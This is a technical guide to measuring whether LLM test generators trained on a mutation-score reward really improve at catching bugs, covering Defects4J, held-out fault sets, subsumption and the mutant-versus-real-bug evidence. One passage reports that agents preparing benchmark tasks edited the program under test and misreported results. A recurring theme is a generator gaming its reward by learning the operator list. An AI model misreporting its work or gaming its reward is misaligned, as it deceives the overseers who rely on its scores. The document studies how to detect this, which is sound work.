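Few studies can use all of Defects4J. Zhao and colleagues started with the 854 bugs in version 3.0 and looked at the methods (Java's term for functions inside a class) that each fix had changed. They used the resulting set in the study of buggy code and again in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), which compares mutation scores with real-bug detection. A method had to satisfy three conditions:

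- It is not private, so a test can call it directly.
- It exists in both the buggy and the fixed version, so the same test can run on both.
- Its buggy version makes at least one developer-written test fail, which rules out changes that only tidied the code or made it faster.

These filters left 318 methods from 233 bugs, or 27% of the original 854 bugs. Some bugs appear more than once because their fixes changed several methods. Counting each bug once is safer for monitoring, because otherwise a fix that changed five methods would carry five times the weight of a fix that changed one.

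The first filter removes some bugs that a generator could catch, since a test can often reach a private method through a public one that calls it. A developer whose generator works on whole classes could keep those bugs. The second filter is harder to relax, and it could skew the sample away from larger fixes, because programmers often add a method when a fix is complicated.

Other researchers have kept quite different numbers of bugs from the same collection. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) evaluates 827 bugs after dropping 27 that ran out of memory or time. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, checked the 835 bugs in version 2.0 and judged 180 of them unsuitable for experiments on automatic repair. In 126 cases, a test gave different results alone and with the rest of its suite. Another 26 bugs did not compile outside Defects4J's own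 tools, 23 gave inconsistent results from run to run, and five failed different tests from those on record.

A developer scoring a test generator does not need to discard all 180 bugs. Repair tools depend on the projects' own tests, but a test generator is scored on the tests it generates, and Defects4J's own commands avoid the compilation failures. The unstable bugs need more caution. Krafczyk and Schmid ran their checks 20 times, and one bug looked stable until the 13th run. When they ran bugs from the same project in parallel, the bugs interfered with each other because their tests wrote to the same temporary files. Giving each run its own temporary directory solved this, and running 15 bugs at once cut the time for the whole collection from 95 hours to under eight.

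### Other collections of human mistakes

Developers can also use BugsInPy, GitBug-Java or the wrong answers that people submit to programming contests.

| Source | Size | Language | Realism | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J 3.0 | 854 bugs, 17 projects | Java | Large real projects, mostly old bugs | About 7 minutes per bug for Krafczyk and Schmid's full check |
| BugsInPy | 501 bugs, 17 projects | Python | Large real projects | A project to build, often with missing dependencies |
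| GitBug-Java | 199 bugs, 55 projects | Java | Real projects, bugs fixed in 2023 | A project to run, with about 412 MiB of stored files per bug |
| Contest submissions | Thousands to over a million programs | Mostly C++, some Python and Java | Short solutions to set problems | One small program, with no project to build |

BugsInPy is the natural choice for a generator that writes Python tests, but its bugs have become harder to reproduce because Python projects depend on many outside packages, and old versions disappear. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) reports that 120 of the 501 bugs failed a reproduction check and another 39 lacked packages needed for development, which leaves 342. Vathana and colleagues kept only 29, requiring each bug to run under Python 3, to have a failing test from before the fix, and to have a patch that clearly identified the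 changed lines.

Silva and colleagues built GitBug-Java to avoid both ageing and leakage. Every bug comes with a complete copy of the software it needs, so it runs offline. All the fixes date from 2023, later than the training data of the models then in use. By contrast, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, found signs that some models had memorised Defects4J fixes. Newer models may well have trained on the GitBug-Java fixes too.

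The bugs are also spread unevenly across the set's 55 projects. The application traccar supplies 81 of the 199 bugs, and the library jsoup supplies another 29. A generator that improved only on traccar could noticeably raise its overall score, so the detection rate should also be calculated for each project. Jsoup also contributes 93 bugs to Defects4J, so the two collections are not fully independent.

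Contest submissions are by far the most plentiful source of bugs that people wrote. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) uses 100,000 wrong submissions to the contest site Codeforces, 200 for each problem. But many wrong submissions fail in the same way. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) starts with 282,458 wrong C++ programs and keeps 9,347 after dropping some problems and selecting programs for variety. It also excludes submissions that failed only because they were too slow or used too much memory. A monitor should exclude them too, because an ordinary unit test checks the answer, not the time or memory used.

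Contests also supply many correct programs for each problem. *CodeContests+* (2025) uses up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and measures how often the tests accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. Defects4J has only one fixed version per bug, so a test can pass by checking for an incidental detail of that version, such as the order of items in a list where any order would do. Running the test on many correct programs would expose the unnecessary check.

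Silva and colleagues accept that contest mistakes are real but consider them unrepresentative of the problems developers face in complex software. For example, contest mistakes rarely involve misusing another team's library or leaving a file open. But contest programs resemble the short exercises used to train generators such as MIST-RL's. If a generator's score rises on contest mistakes but not on Defects4J, it may be better at finding faults but unable to construct the objects that a large Java project requires. The share of its tests that compile would help distinguish this from a failure to choose inputs that expose the bugs.

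### Which bugs never enter the record

A bug enters Defects4J only if somebody noticed it, fixed it and wrote a test for it, and the curators could separate the fix from other changes. Other bugs are missing, so a detection rate of 40% on Defects4J does not mean that the generator would catch 40% of the bugs in a new program.

Some of the missing bugs are easy ones that a programmer catches within minutes. These seldom reach the project's history, although catching them is much of a test suite's purpose. Rafi, Chen and colleagues, in *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, traced the history of 1,655 tests that reveal 809 bugs. Developers had added 55% of the tests after the bug report and changed another 22%. In one typical case, a library for reading command-line options mistook a value that began with a hyphen for a new option. No existing test failed,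 and the developers wrote one as part of the fix. The projects' existing tests had therefore missed most of the recorded bugs.

Other bugs are missing because they are hard to find or reproduce. Silva and colleagues had to drop 100 of their 341 candidates because the results varied between runs or the bug would not reproduce offline. The dropped candidates probably include many bugs that depend on timing or a network connection. The remaining fixes are mostly small, with a median of one changed file and 11 changed lines.

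This bias does less harm when a developer compares checkpoints, since all of them are scored on the same bugs. A rise from 20% to 25% is still a real improvement on that kind of bug if it is larger than chance would produce. But the comparison does not show whether the generator has become better or worse at catching kinds of bugs that the set lacks. If training taught it to stop writing tests for simultaneous access to shared data, the Defects4J score might not change.

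Contest submissions have a different bias. The site records every failed attempt, including careless slips and mistakes that the contestant never managed to fix. But it labels a program wrong only if the contest's own tests catch the error, so programs with the subtlest mistakes can be labeled correct.

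## Refreshing the fault set without losing comparability

If developers replace a fixed collection such as Defects4J at intervals, two checkpoints may score differently only because the faults changed.

### What new faults protect against

A fixed fault set ages partly because models memorise it. *BenchChecker* (2026) explains that code models are trained on copies of public repositories up to a cutoff date, because models trained on older code tend to call outdated functions. A bug that a project fixed in March is new to a model whose training data ends in January, but the next model has probably seen the fix.

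Developers also tune to a fixed fault set. If a team tries twenty combinations of prompts and training settings and keeps the one that scores highest on the same 200 bugs, part of the winning score comes from luck on those bugs. Held-out faults should never influence this choice, but developers who see the scores every week find them hard to ignore. A new batch of faults removes the advantage because no one has used it to choose settings yet.

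Adding new faults does not fill the gaps in how people collect them. A new batch of repository bugs still leaves out bugs that nobody noticed or could reproduce. Using recent faults also protects less against training leakage than it seems to. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) warns that any data already on the public internet may leak into training, however recent it is.

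### Collecting newly fixed bugs

One source of new faults is the continuing history of public software projects. Collecting them takes five steps:

1. Set the cutoff at the latest date in the training data of any model in the comparison.
2. Search public repositories for later changes that fix a bug and add or alter a test.
3. Rebuild each project as it stood just before and just after the fix.
4. Run the tests several times on both versions. Keep the bug if at least one test always fails before the fix and passes after it.
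5. Check that the test fails because of the bug and not for some unrelated reason.

In step 2, the date of the bug report is safer to use than the date of the fix, because people often discuss a bug publicly for months before anyone fixes it. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) used the report date when collecting 1,319 issues from Python projects for SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark for coding agents.

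Step 3 used to take the most labour. Zhang and colleagues gave it to a language-model agent, which reads a project's installation instructions and tries commands until the project's tests pass. Old projects often fail to install because they don't specify which versions of other packages they need, so the installer picks the newest. The researchers therefore made the installer ignore any package version released after the code. *GitBug-Actions* (Saavedra, Silva and Monperrus, 2023) instead reuses the automatic test instructions that many projects already keep on GitHub.

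Most candidates fail at some stage. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, looked for regressions, which are bugs that a change introduces into working code. They searched commit messages from 2023 to 2025 for fixes that named the change that caused the bug. In one case, programmers tidying the monitoring program Checkmk had replaced `None` with an empty list to represent missing information. The program then reported a network link as down when it should have judged the link by its traffic. Of five candidate tests, four passed on both the buggy and the correct version, and one revealed the bug.

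Shi and colleagues tried 522 candidates from 11 Python projects and kept 172. They rejected 141 because no test failed on the faulty version and 48 because a test failed on the fixed version. Another 62 did not run properly, and 35 lacked enough evidence that the two changes were related. They rejected the remaining 64 because the agents preparing them broke the rules, for example by editing the program under test or misreporting results. A developer who automates the work therefore needs an independent check on the agents. The researchers used a second language model to review each agent's actions, then repeated the tests in a fresh environment. The process cost about $1 in model fees per accepted bug, not counting the rejected candidates.

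Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) collected code changes more generally for *TestEvo-Bench*. Of 2,262 popular Java repositories, 248 built and ran their tests successfully. The researchers examined up to 300 recent commits in each of the 248, which produced 59,950 candidate records of tests and the code they exercise. Running the tests on the old and new code and filtering the results left 746 tasks in which an agent writes new tests and 509 in which it updates old ones. Every task carries the date of the code change, so a developer can select those that follow a model's cutoff. The researchers plan to add new tasks periodically.

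Some of these changes look like ordinary bug fixes. In one, a function recognised a call to `eval` only when the call was the entire expression, though it should also have recognised one inside a longer expression. Other changes add features, and the benchmark gives credit for a new test that fails to compile on the old code. A developer monitoring bug detection should keep only the bug fixes and disregard compilation failures, as in the Defects4J procedure.

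Newer collections also cover other languages, such as *Defects4C* (2025), which gathers C and C++ bugs in a similar way, with people confirming the fixes and tests. Shi and colleagues note, however, that software agents increasingly write and modify code. A collector who wants human-written bugs now has to check whether a person wrote the faulty lines, as well as when they were fixed.

### Injecting faults into recent code

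Developers can obtain new faults much faster by running a mutation tool on code written after the cutoff. They then remove duplicates and mutants that no test can kill.

*PITMuS* (Tasnim and Hossain, 2026) reconstructs the source code of mutants made by PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java. PIT saves time by altering the compiled program instead of its source code. Its report gives the line and the type of change, but that may not identify the mutant. If a line contains both `index + 1` and `length + index`, "replaced addition with subtraction" could refer to either. PITMuS uses the mutant's position in the compiled program to work out which addition changed, then makes the same change in the source. It saves the original function, the faulty one and any documentation, so a developer can inspect the fault or show the faulty code to a test generator. On eight open-source projects, it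 reconstructed 69,198 of PIT's 69,229 mutants.

A new release may contain mostly old code. The eight projects include Commons Lang and jsoup, which also supply bugs to Defects4J. Most of the code in the next release of such a library will be years old, and a generator may already have learned good tests for it. In TestEvo-Bench, Wang and colleagues mutate only lines that a change added or modified, with at most ten mutants per file. If the change was made after the cutoff, the mutant and the code around it are new.

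One of the twelve PIT operators used in this experiment removes conditions from the code and produced 52% of the mutants, so a random sample would mostly measure how well a generator's tests catch that change. Another 8,160 mutants delete a call to a function that returns nothing. MIST-RL's operators make no such change, so these mutants would make a more informative held-out set for a generator trained on MIST-RL's reward.

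### Comparing scores across batches

A developer who keeps a copy of an old checkpoint can run it on a new batch of bugs to check whether a change in detection rate comes from training or from the batch. Suppose checkpoint A detected 40% of the bugs in the old batch, and three months later checkpoint B detects 34% of those in a new batch. If A detects only 33% of the new batch, the drop from 40% to 34% suggests that the new bugs are harder to detect, rather than that training has made the generator worse.

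| | Old batch | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 40% | 33% |
| Checkpoint B | Not run | 34% |

The six-point fall has two parts:

34 − 40 = (33 − 40) + (34 − 33) = −7 + 1.

Before allowing for noise, A scores seven points lower on the new batch than on the old one, and B scores one point higher than A on the same bugs, a difference of one bug in a batch of 100.

Here A is the reference generator, a frozen test generator that the developer runs on every new batch to measure how hard the batch is. The prompt, the number of tests and the time limits must also stay the same. *SWE-rebench* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark for coding agents, similarly runs every model with identical prompts and agent software. The developer should also keep a copy of the reference generator's weights, because a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only as an online service.

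The reference shows that a batch is harder but not why. Zhang and colleagues found that the same agents scored lower on their new issues than on the older SWE-bench, and suspect overfitting to the old benchmark. On TestEvo-Bench, the best agents succeeded on 77.5% of test-writing tasks overall, but success declined gradually on more recent tasks. Either result could occur because the models memorised older material or because the newer tasks are harder. Comparing models with different training cutoffs would help, since memorisation should make each model's score drop after its own cutoff, while harder tasks should lower all the scores at the same date.

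The cause matters less when A and B come from the same base model, because anything that model memorised helps both. It matters a lot when B has a newer base model. If projects fixed the bugs after A's training cutoff but before B's, B's extra point might come from memorisation.

The scoring system can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a language model grades another system and the grader may change. It proposes having the grader rescore a fixed set of items at intervals. Since the items and their human labels never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader. A developer could likewise rerun A on some old bugs each time. If A's score on them changes by more than it usually varies between runs, something in the setup has probably changed, such as the Java version.

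Gains measured in percentage points also depend on how hard the batch is. Suppose a later checkpoint C has 1.5 times A's odds of detecting a bug, where the odds are the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss. C would score about 42% on a batch where A scores 33%, and about 93% on a batch where A scores 90%. The same improvement appears as nine points on the first batch and three on the second, so a reference that scores near the middle is more useful than one that catches nearly everything or nearly nothing.

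### Overlapping batches and retiring faults

Developers can also keep some faults from one batch to the next. Designers of psychological tests do the same with questions, which they call anchor items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes how they use these items to put scores from different occasions on a common scale. Repeating faults is especially helpful if developers can no longer run the old model.

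*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a general benchmark of about 1,000 questions. Each update replaces about a sixth of them, so the whole set changes roughly every six months. After two updates, average scores had fallen by about 1.2%, while the ranking of models had barely changed. Some of this stability is guaranteed because most questions carry over from one update to the next. Similarly, if a test generator scores seven points lower on the new sixth of a fault set than on the faults it replaced, its overall score falls by only 1.2 points.

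Developers should report scores on kept and new faults separately. Suppose generators A and B score 40% and 46% on the kept faults, but 33% and 34% on the new ones. B's gain over A is six points on the kept faults but only one point on the new ones. If noise cannot explain the difference, the developers have probably tuned to the kept faults, or some of those faults have entered the training data.

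Developers should remove a fault once a model in the comparison could have trained on its fix, once they have used it to choose prompts or settings, or once it no longer runs reliably. White and colleagues remove the oldest and the easiest questions first. Removing easy questions keeps a benchmark challenging, but it also lowers scores. If checkpoint A detects 40 of 100 faults and the developer drops ten that every checkpoint detects, A's score falls from 40% to 33% (30 of 90), although neither A nor the remaining faults have changed. The developer should therefore recalculate earlier scores on the remaining faults.

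Dropping bugs because A in particular caught them would be worse. A caught some of them by luck, so removing them takes away A's lucky successes but leaves B's, which makes B look better than it is. Retiring bugs by age avoids this bias.

### How often a refresh is possible

The supply of new bugs limits how often a developer can refresh the fault set. The number of bugs needed depends on how small a change the monitor must detect, but 200 serves as an example. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the size and dates of each collection.

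| Collection | Size | Period | Added per month | Time to collect 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Python regressions | 172 | 2023 to 2025 | 5 | 42 months |
| Silva and colleagues, Java bugs | 199 | January to November 2023 | 19 | 11 months |
| Zhang and colleagues, Python issues | 1,319 | January 2024 to April 2025 | 84 | 2 to 3 months |

The rates differ mainly because the researchers searched different numbers of projects and applied different filters. Even the fastest rate may be too slow for a monthly refresh. When Zhao and colleagues selected bugs suitable for testing single functions, they kept 27% of Defects4J. If the same share of Zhang and colleagues' issues were suitable, collecting 200 suitable ones would take about nine months.

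Each new base model also resets the date after which fixes count as new. If its training data ends in January and reinforcement learning begins in July, the developer has only six months of new fixes. That would be about 500 issues at Zhang and colleagues' rate, but about 110 bugs at Silva and colleagues' rate. Small sets are common in research on program repair too. One collection in *CausalRepair* (2026) contains just 29 bugs from after March 2023.

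Automation can increase the supply considerably. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages, but it releases them for training as well as evaluation, so a monitor can use them only if the generator's training data excludes them. A practical compromise is to replace the injected faults every month and the human-written bugs once or twice a year, and to run the reference generator on every batch of both.

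### Rode0day: new bugs every month

Security researchers who study fuzzers, tools that feed programs large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, have already tried frequent refreshes with injected bugs. *Rode0day* (Fasano, 2019) describes a monthly bug-finding contest that began in May 2018. In its first year, the organisers injected thousands of bugs into more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders.

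Most of the bugs came from a tool called LAVA. It finds parts of an input file that have little effect on the program, then adds code that corrupts memory when those parts hold a particular value. For example, the program might crash only if four bytes match a chosen number. A later version required three values to satisfy an equation such as xy − z = C, but fuzzers could set x and y to zero, which left only z to find.

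*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers on 20 targets, 16 of them from Rode0day. In 733,000 CPU-hours, the fuzzers found 3,421 injected bugs but none of the at least 50 publicly reported real bugs that three of the programs also contained.

The zero overstates the difference. Most of the real bugs were visible only with a memory checker, which the researchers had left off because injected bugs crash the program without one. All 17 of the real bugs they examined in the network tool tcpdump needed command-line options that the experiments did not use. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types.

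Still, the injected bugs were easier to reach. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of 204 injected bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two of the real bugs in `file` could be detected without a memory checker, but a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that code to reach either one.

AFL, a popular fuzzer, found 15 of 861 injected bugs in day-long runs. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each compiled program, it found 655, because LAVA's trigger values were among those constants. The same method would work on a new set of simple LAVA bugs that no fuzzer had seen, but it would do little to find a real bug that depends on a calculation rather than a fixed value.

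Running AFL without the list on each monthly batch, as a reference fuzzer, would not have revealed the problem. The comparison would have correctly shown that AFL with the list was far better at finding injected bugs. Bundt and colleagues do not recommend abandoning such bugs, but they want future ones to resemble real bugs more closely. The same limitation applies to a test generator that has learned the operator list, because the list works just as well on new code. New faults of an old kind can expose memorisation of particular faults, but they cannot show whether the generator catches other kinds.

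## Measuring how far the held-out faults differ from the training faults

To check before training whether a held-out set repeats the training faults in another form, a developer can run a large pool of tests on both sets and compare which tests catch which faults.

### Why code text is a poor guide

Comparing the text of the edits doesn't require running any code, but it is an unreliable way to tell whether two faults fail on the same inputs. In the shipping example, `cost += 11` and `cost -= 10` look different but fail on the same inputs. The mutants `weight >= 20` and `weight > 21` change the same comparison by a character or two, yet no test with a whole-number weight kills both, because one fails only at 20 kilograms and the other only at 21.

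In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) looked for a link between textual and behavioural similarity in 592 bugs from Defects4J and about 2.6 million mutants from four tools. They measured textual similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share, and behavioural similarity with the Ochiai coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when no test detects both faults and 1 when exactly the same tests detect both.

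How similar a mutant's text was to a bug was almost unrelated to its Ochiai coefficient with that bug. The coefficient averaged 0.419 for the mutants with the closest text, 0.402 for the most distant and 0.406 for mutants picked at random. In one example, a programmer had left out a check for a missing value. A mutant that kept the check but made its condition always true behaved identically to the bug, although its BLEU score against the bug was only 0.48.

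Ojdanic and colleagues compared mutants with real bugs rather than with other mutants, but the reason for their result applies to both comparisons. A one-character edit can change a program's output for every input or for only one, and the text of the edit does not show which. Text comparison is still a quick way to remove exact duplicates.

### Coupling, subsumption and the Ochiai coefficient

Three measures of behaviour are in common use, and all can be read from a table of tests and faults. The table below shows four rewarded mutants of the shipping function, the withheld mutant and the human-like bug. Each test specifies a weight and whether delivery is express.

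| Fault | (20, False) | (21, False) | (22, False) | (1, True) | (21, True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded: `weight >= 20` | killed | – | – | – | – |
| Rewarded: `weight > 21` | – | killed | – | – | killed |
| Rewarded: `cost += 11` | – | killed | killed | – | killed |
| Rewarded: `3 * cost` | – | – | – | killed | killed |
| Withheld: `cost -= 10` | – | killed | killed | – | killed |
| Bug: doubles before adding 10 | – | – | – | – | killed |

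An artificial fault is **coupled** to a real bug when tests that detect the bug also kill the artificial fault. Only the test at (21, True) detects the doubling bug. That test kills every mutant in the table except `weight >= 20`, so the other four mutants are coupled to the bug.

Coupling means that tests that find the bug also kill the mutants. A reward for killing mutants relies on the converse, that tests that kill the mutants also find the bug, which coupling does not guarantee. The first four tests kill all five mutants but miss the bug.

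One fault **subsumes** another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. This can be checked for any two faults. Two tests kill the rewarded mutant `weight > 21`, and both also kill the withheld mutant `cost -= 10`, so the first subsumes the second. Any suite that kills all the rewarded mutants therefore also kills `cost -= 10`.

No rewarded mutant subsumes the bug. For each of the four, the table contains a test that kills the mutant and misses the bug, so a suite of those tests earns full marks without finding the bug. In general, some suite kills every training fault and misses a held-out fault if and only if no training fault subsumes the held-out one.

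These relations depend on the tests in the pool. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) calls subsumption "dynamic" when it is judged from a finite set of tests, and requires that at least one test kills the first fault. Without that condition, a fault that no test kills would subsume every fault. In the table, the bug subsumes `weight > 21`. Adding a test at (22, True) breaks the relation, because the buggy function returns 108 instead of 118 while the mutant returns the right answer. The mutant is also no longer coupled to the bug. No general method can settle subsumption for every possible input (*Cerebro*, 2021), so the pool should be large and varied.

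**The Ochiai coefficient** gives a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no. If K(a) is the set of tests that kill fault a, then

Ochiai(a, b) = |K(a) ∩ K(b)| / √(|K(a)| · |K(b)|),

where the vertical bars mean the number of tests in a set. For `weight > 21` and `cost -= 10`, two tests kill both, two kill the first and three kill the second, so the coefficient is 2/√6, or 0.82.

| Rewarded mutant | Ochiai with `cost -= 10` | Ochiai with the bug |
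|---|---|---|
| `weight >= 20` | 0 | 0 |
| `weight > 21` | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| `cost += 11` | 1 | 0.58 |
| `3 * cost` | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The withheld mutant has a perfect match among the rewarded ones, and the bug does not.

Because the coefficient is symmetric, it can miss redundancy. Suppose the developer had withheld `5 - 2 * weight`, a mutant that all five tests kill. Its highest coefficient with any of the four rewarded mutants is 0.77, so it looks somewhat different from them, but each of the four subsumes it. A developer also needs the subsumption check.

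An average coefficient can also mislead, because one very similar training fault is enough to make a held-out fault redundant. For each held-out fault, the developer should therefore record the highest coefficient with any training fault. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that only about 1% of mutants had a coefficient above 0.5 with the real bug they were compared to, but half of the bugs had at least one mutant with a coefficient of 0.9 or more. Wang and colleagues, who trained models on mutants coupled to real bugs, averaged the coefficient over all the mutants made for each bug and then over all the bugs, which is a fair way to compare two mutation tools. Their method raised this average from 0.256 to 0.384.

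*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compares two families of faults in this way. It creates mutants by altering the description of what a program should do, so that the resulting program is similar but behaves differently. It then measures how much these mutants overlap in behaviour with rule-based ones, and how often mutants in each family subsume those in the other. Checking subsumption in both directions is useful for monitoring because held-out faults that training faults subsume add nothing, while those that subsume training faults are harder versions of them.

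### Counting the held-out faults that die anyway

Subsumption identifies the held-out faults that a perfect training score guarantees. Many others will die in practice because the tests that kill the training faults usually happen to kill them too. A developer can measure this in four steps:

1. Collect a large pool of tests for each program from several sources, such as the project's developers, a search-based tool and language models outside the training run. Discard tests that fail on the correct program.
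2. Run every test on every training fault and every held-out fault, and record the kills.
3. Take the tests in random order and keep each one that kills a training fault still alive. Stop when no remaining test would kill another. Repeat with a hundred or so different orders.
4. Record the share of held-out faults that each suite kills, and compare it with the share killed by randomly chosen suites of the same size.

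In the small table, every suite built from the four rewarded mutants kills `cost -= 10`. The suite catches the bug in two-thirds of the test orders, because it leaves out (21, True) only when (21, False) and (1, True) both come earlier. These suites contain three tests on average. Random suites of the same sizes would include (21, True) 60% of the time, so targeting the rewarded mutants raises the chance of catching the bug only from 60% to 67%.

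Comparing with random suites helps explain a high kill rate on held-out faults. If random suites kill far fewer of these faults, the training faults are steering the tests towards them; if random suites kill almost as many, the held-out faults are easy. In either case, few faults remain that could distinguish a generator that has learned to find faults from one that has learned the operator list. If 95% of 200 held-out faults are killed as a by-product, only ten remain. Offutt and colleagues obtained scores of this kind in their work on selective mutation, so a withheld family of traditional mutants needs checking first.

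Suites that kill every training fault are stronger than those most generators write. The developer should therefore repeat step 3, stopping at lower training scores such as 70% and 90%. Suppose the suites kill 50% of the held-out faults at a training score of 70%, and 80% at a training score of 90%. A generator whose training score rises from 70% to 90% could then gain about 30 points on the held-out faults by learning only to kill the training faults.

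The check is limited because suites drawn from a varied pool contain many tests that don't help earn the reward, or that help in an unusual way. A trained generator may settle on a narrower style and miss held-out faults that the pool's suites catch by chance. A high by-product rate is a good reason to look for better faults, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained generator will reach the same rate.

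### Faults that are too close and faults that are too far

One way a held-out set can fail is that its faults are too similar to the training faults. The generator's scores on the two sets then rise together, and the developer takes the held-out score as confirmation of the training score, although it measures nearly the same thing.

If the faults are too far from anything the generator can do, the score stays near zero throughout. The environment may prevent the generator from reaching them, as with the tcpdump bugs that Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers could not reach without the right command-line options. A unit-test generator whose tests run without a network has the same difficulty with a bug that appears only when a connection drops. The generator may also lack a skill. For example, a bug in how two threads share data may need a test that controls their timing, which a generator trained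 on short, single-threaded exercises has never had to write.

Unreachable faults also make changes in the overall score smaller. Suppose 60 of 100 held-out faults are unreachable and the generator's detection rate on the other 40 falls from 50% to 40%. The overall score falls only from 20% to 16%, which is easier to dismiss as noise.

To find these faults, the developer can first run a test known to reveal each fault in the environment that the generator's tests use. If the test cannot run there, the problem is the environment. Otherwise, the developer can sample many suites, perhaps fifty per program, from the starting model and from a stronger one. If some of these suites catch a fault, it is feasible to detect. The developer can keep the faults that no suite catches on a separate list and run them occasionally in case a later checkpoint can catch them.

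A low score at the start is no reason to discard a fault. If the starting model catches it in three suites out of fifty, training has plenty of room to improve. A fault can also be far from the training faults and still be easy to catch. For example, a test only has to send a heavy parcel by express to trigger the doubling bug.

### The evidence on mutants and real bugs

We can trust a training score more if the tests that kill mutants also tend to catch bugs that people write. Researchers have measured how often this happens in several ways, and their results seem at first to conflict.

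Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 bugs from five Java programs, using about 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they took a version of the developers' test suite that didn't reveal the bug and added a test that did. They counted the bug as coupled to the mutants if the added test killed at least one mutant that the suite had missed. By this standard, 73% of the bugs were coupled.

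Much of the effect came from running more code. The added test killed 28 more mutants on average when it reached new statements but only two more when it did not, and about 40% of the tests that reached no new statements killed no additional mutants. Conditional, relational and statement-deletion mutants were coupled to real bugs more often than other kinds, which strengthens the case for holding out statement deletion when monitoring a generator trained on MIST-RL's reward.

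The other 95 bugs were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues judged that stronger versions of existing mutation operators could represent 25 of them and that new operators could represent another seven. They found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, or 17% of all bugs. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong. In others, the program called a similar but incorrect function, such as one that returns a percentage when it needed a cumulative percentage.

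If the suite already contained the other four tests in the table, the doubling bug would count as uncoupled under this procedure, because (21, True) would kill no new mutant. Many uncoupled bugs may be like this. The right test catches them easily, but a generator rewarded only for new kills would earn nothing for writing that test. Uncoupled bugs are therefore particularly informative as held-out faults. A developer could apply the same procedure to a set of human-written bugs and report detection rates for coupled and uncoupled bugs separately.

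Stricter definitions give lower figures. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, called a mutant strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real bug, and for the same reasons. They mutated only the lines that each fix had touched, which should favour close matches. Only 9.92% of the 32,002 mutants met this standard, and about half of the 144 bugs had at least one such mutant. Mutants that swap one assignment operator for another, such as `+=` for `-=`, were among the most strongly coupled, although there were only 18 of them, all from one library. The redundant `cost -= 10` is also a mutant of this kind, so a held-out mutant has to meet two separate requirements, resembling real bugs and differing from the training faults.

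Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites with three automatic tools and found that suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real bug. They controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. Larger suites tend to kill more mutants and catch more bugs, so mutation score and bug detection could rise together even if killing mutants had no bearing on finding bugs.

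Papadakis and colleagues tested this explanation on 231 Java bugs and 68 C bugs. They drew 10,000 suites of random sizes from a pool of tests for each bug, and most of the correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they compared suites of equal size, the correlations dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. They think these correlations are weak because most mutants behave nothing like the bug in question, so kills of irrelevant mutants far outnumber the few that matter.

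The mutation score still had some use despite the weak correlation. Among suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores detected the bug significantly more often than random suites for 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. Detection did not improve significantly for 40% of the Java bugs.

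Monitoring should use a fixed number of tests per function. If a later checkpoint writes twelve tests per function where an earlier one wrote six, its scores on training faults and held-out faults may both rise even if the individual tests are no better.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the analysis with language models. Eleven models, two of them run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, wrote 101,123 tests for the 318 Defects4J methods described earlier. For the comparison with mutation score, the models read the fixed code. The researchers then calculated the correlation in three ways:

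| What they compared | Correlation between raw mutation score and bug detection |
|---|---|
| The 13 model settings, one overall score each | 0.863 |
| The same settings, with 3, 5 or 10 tests per suite | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| Random groups of 100 methods, all models pooled | 0.475 |
| Random groups of 100 methods, one model at a time | Weak, below 0.4 |

Models with higher mutation scores therefore tended to catch more real bugs, and the number of tests explained little of this relationship. Within a single model, the mutation score was a much weaker predictor of which groups of methods would have their bugs caught.

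The strong correlation is based on only 13 data points. Branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise, correlated with bug detection about as strongly, at 0.861. When the researchers counted only mutants in code that the tests had run, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection fell to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. A likely explanation is that a more capable model writes more tests that compile, reaches more of the code and checks the answers better, which raises all of these scores.

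### Why the correlations do not settle what training does

None of these studies followed a test generator while it trained on its mutation score. They compared suites or models that differed for other reasons, and the relation may change once the score becomes the training target.

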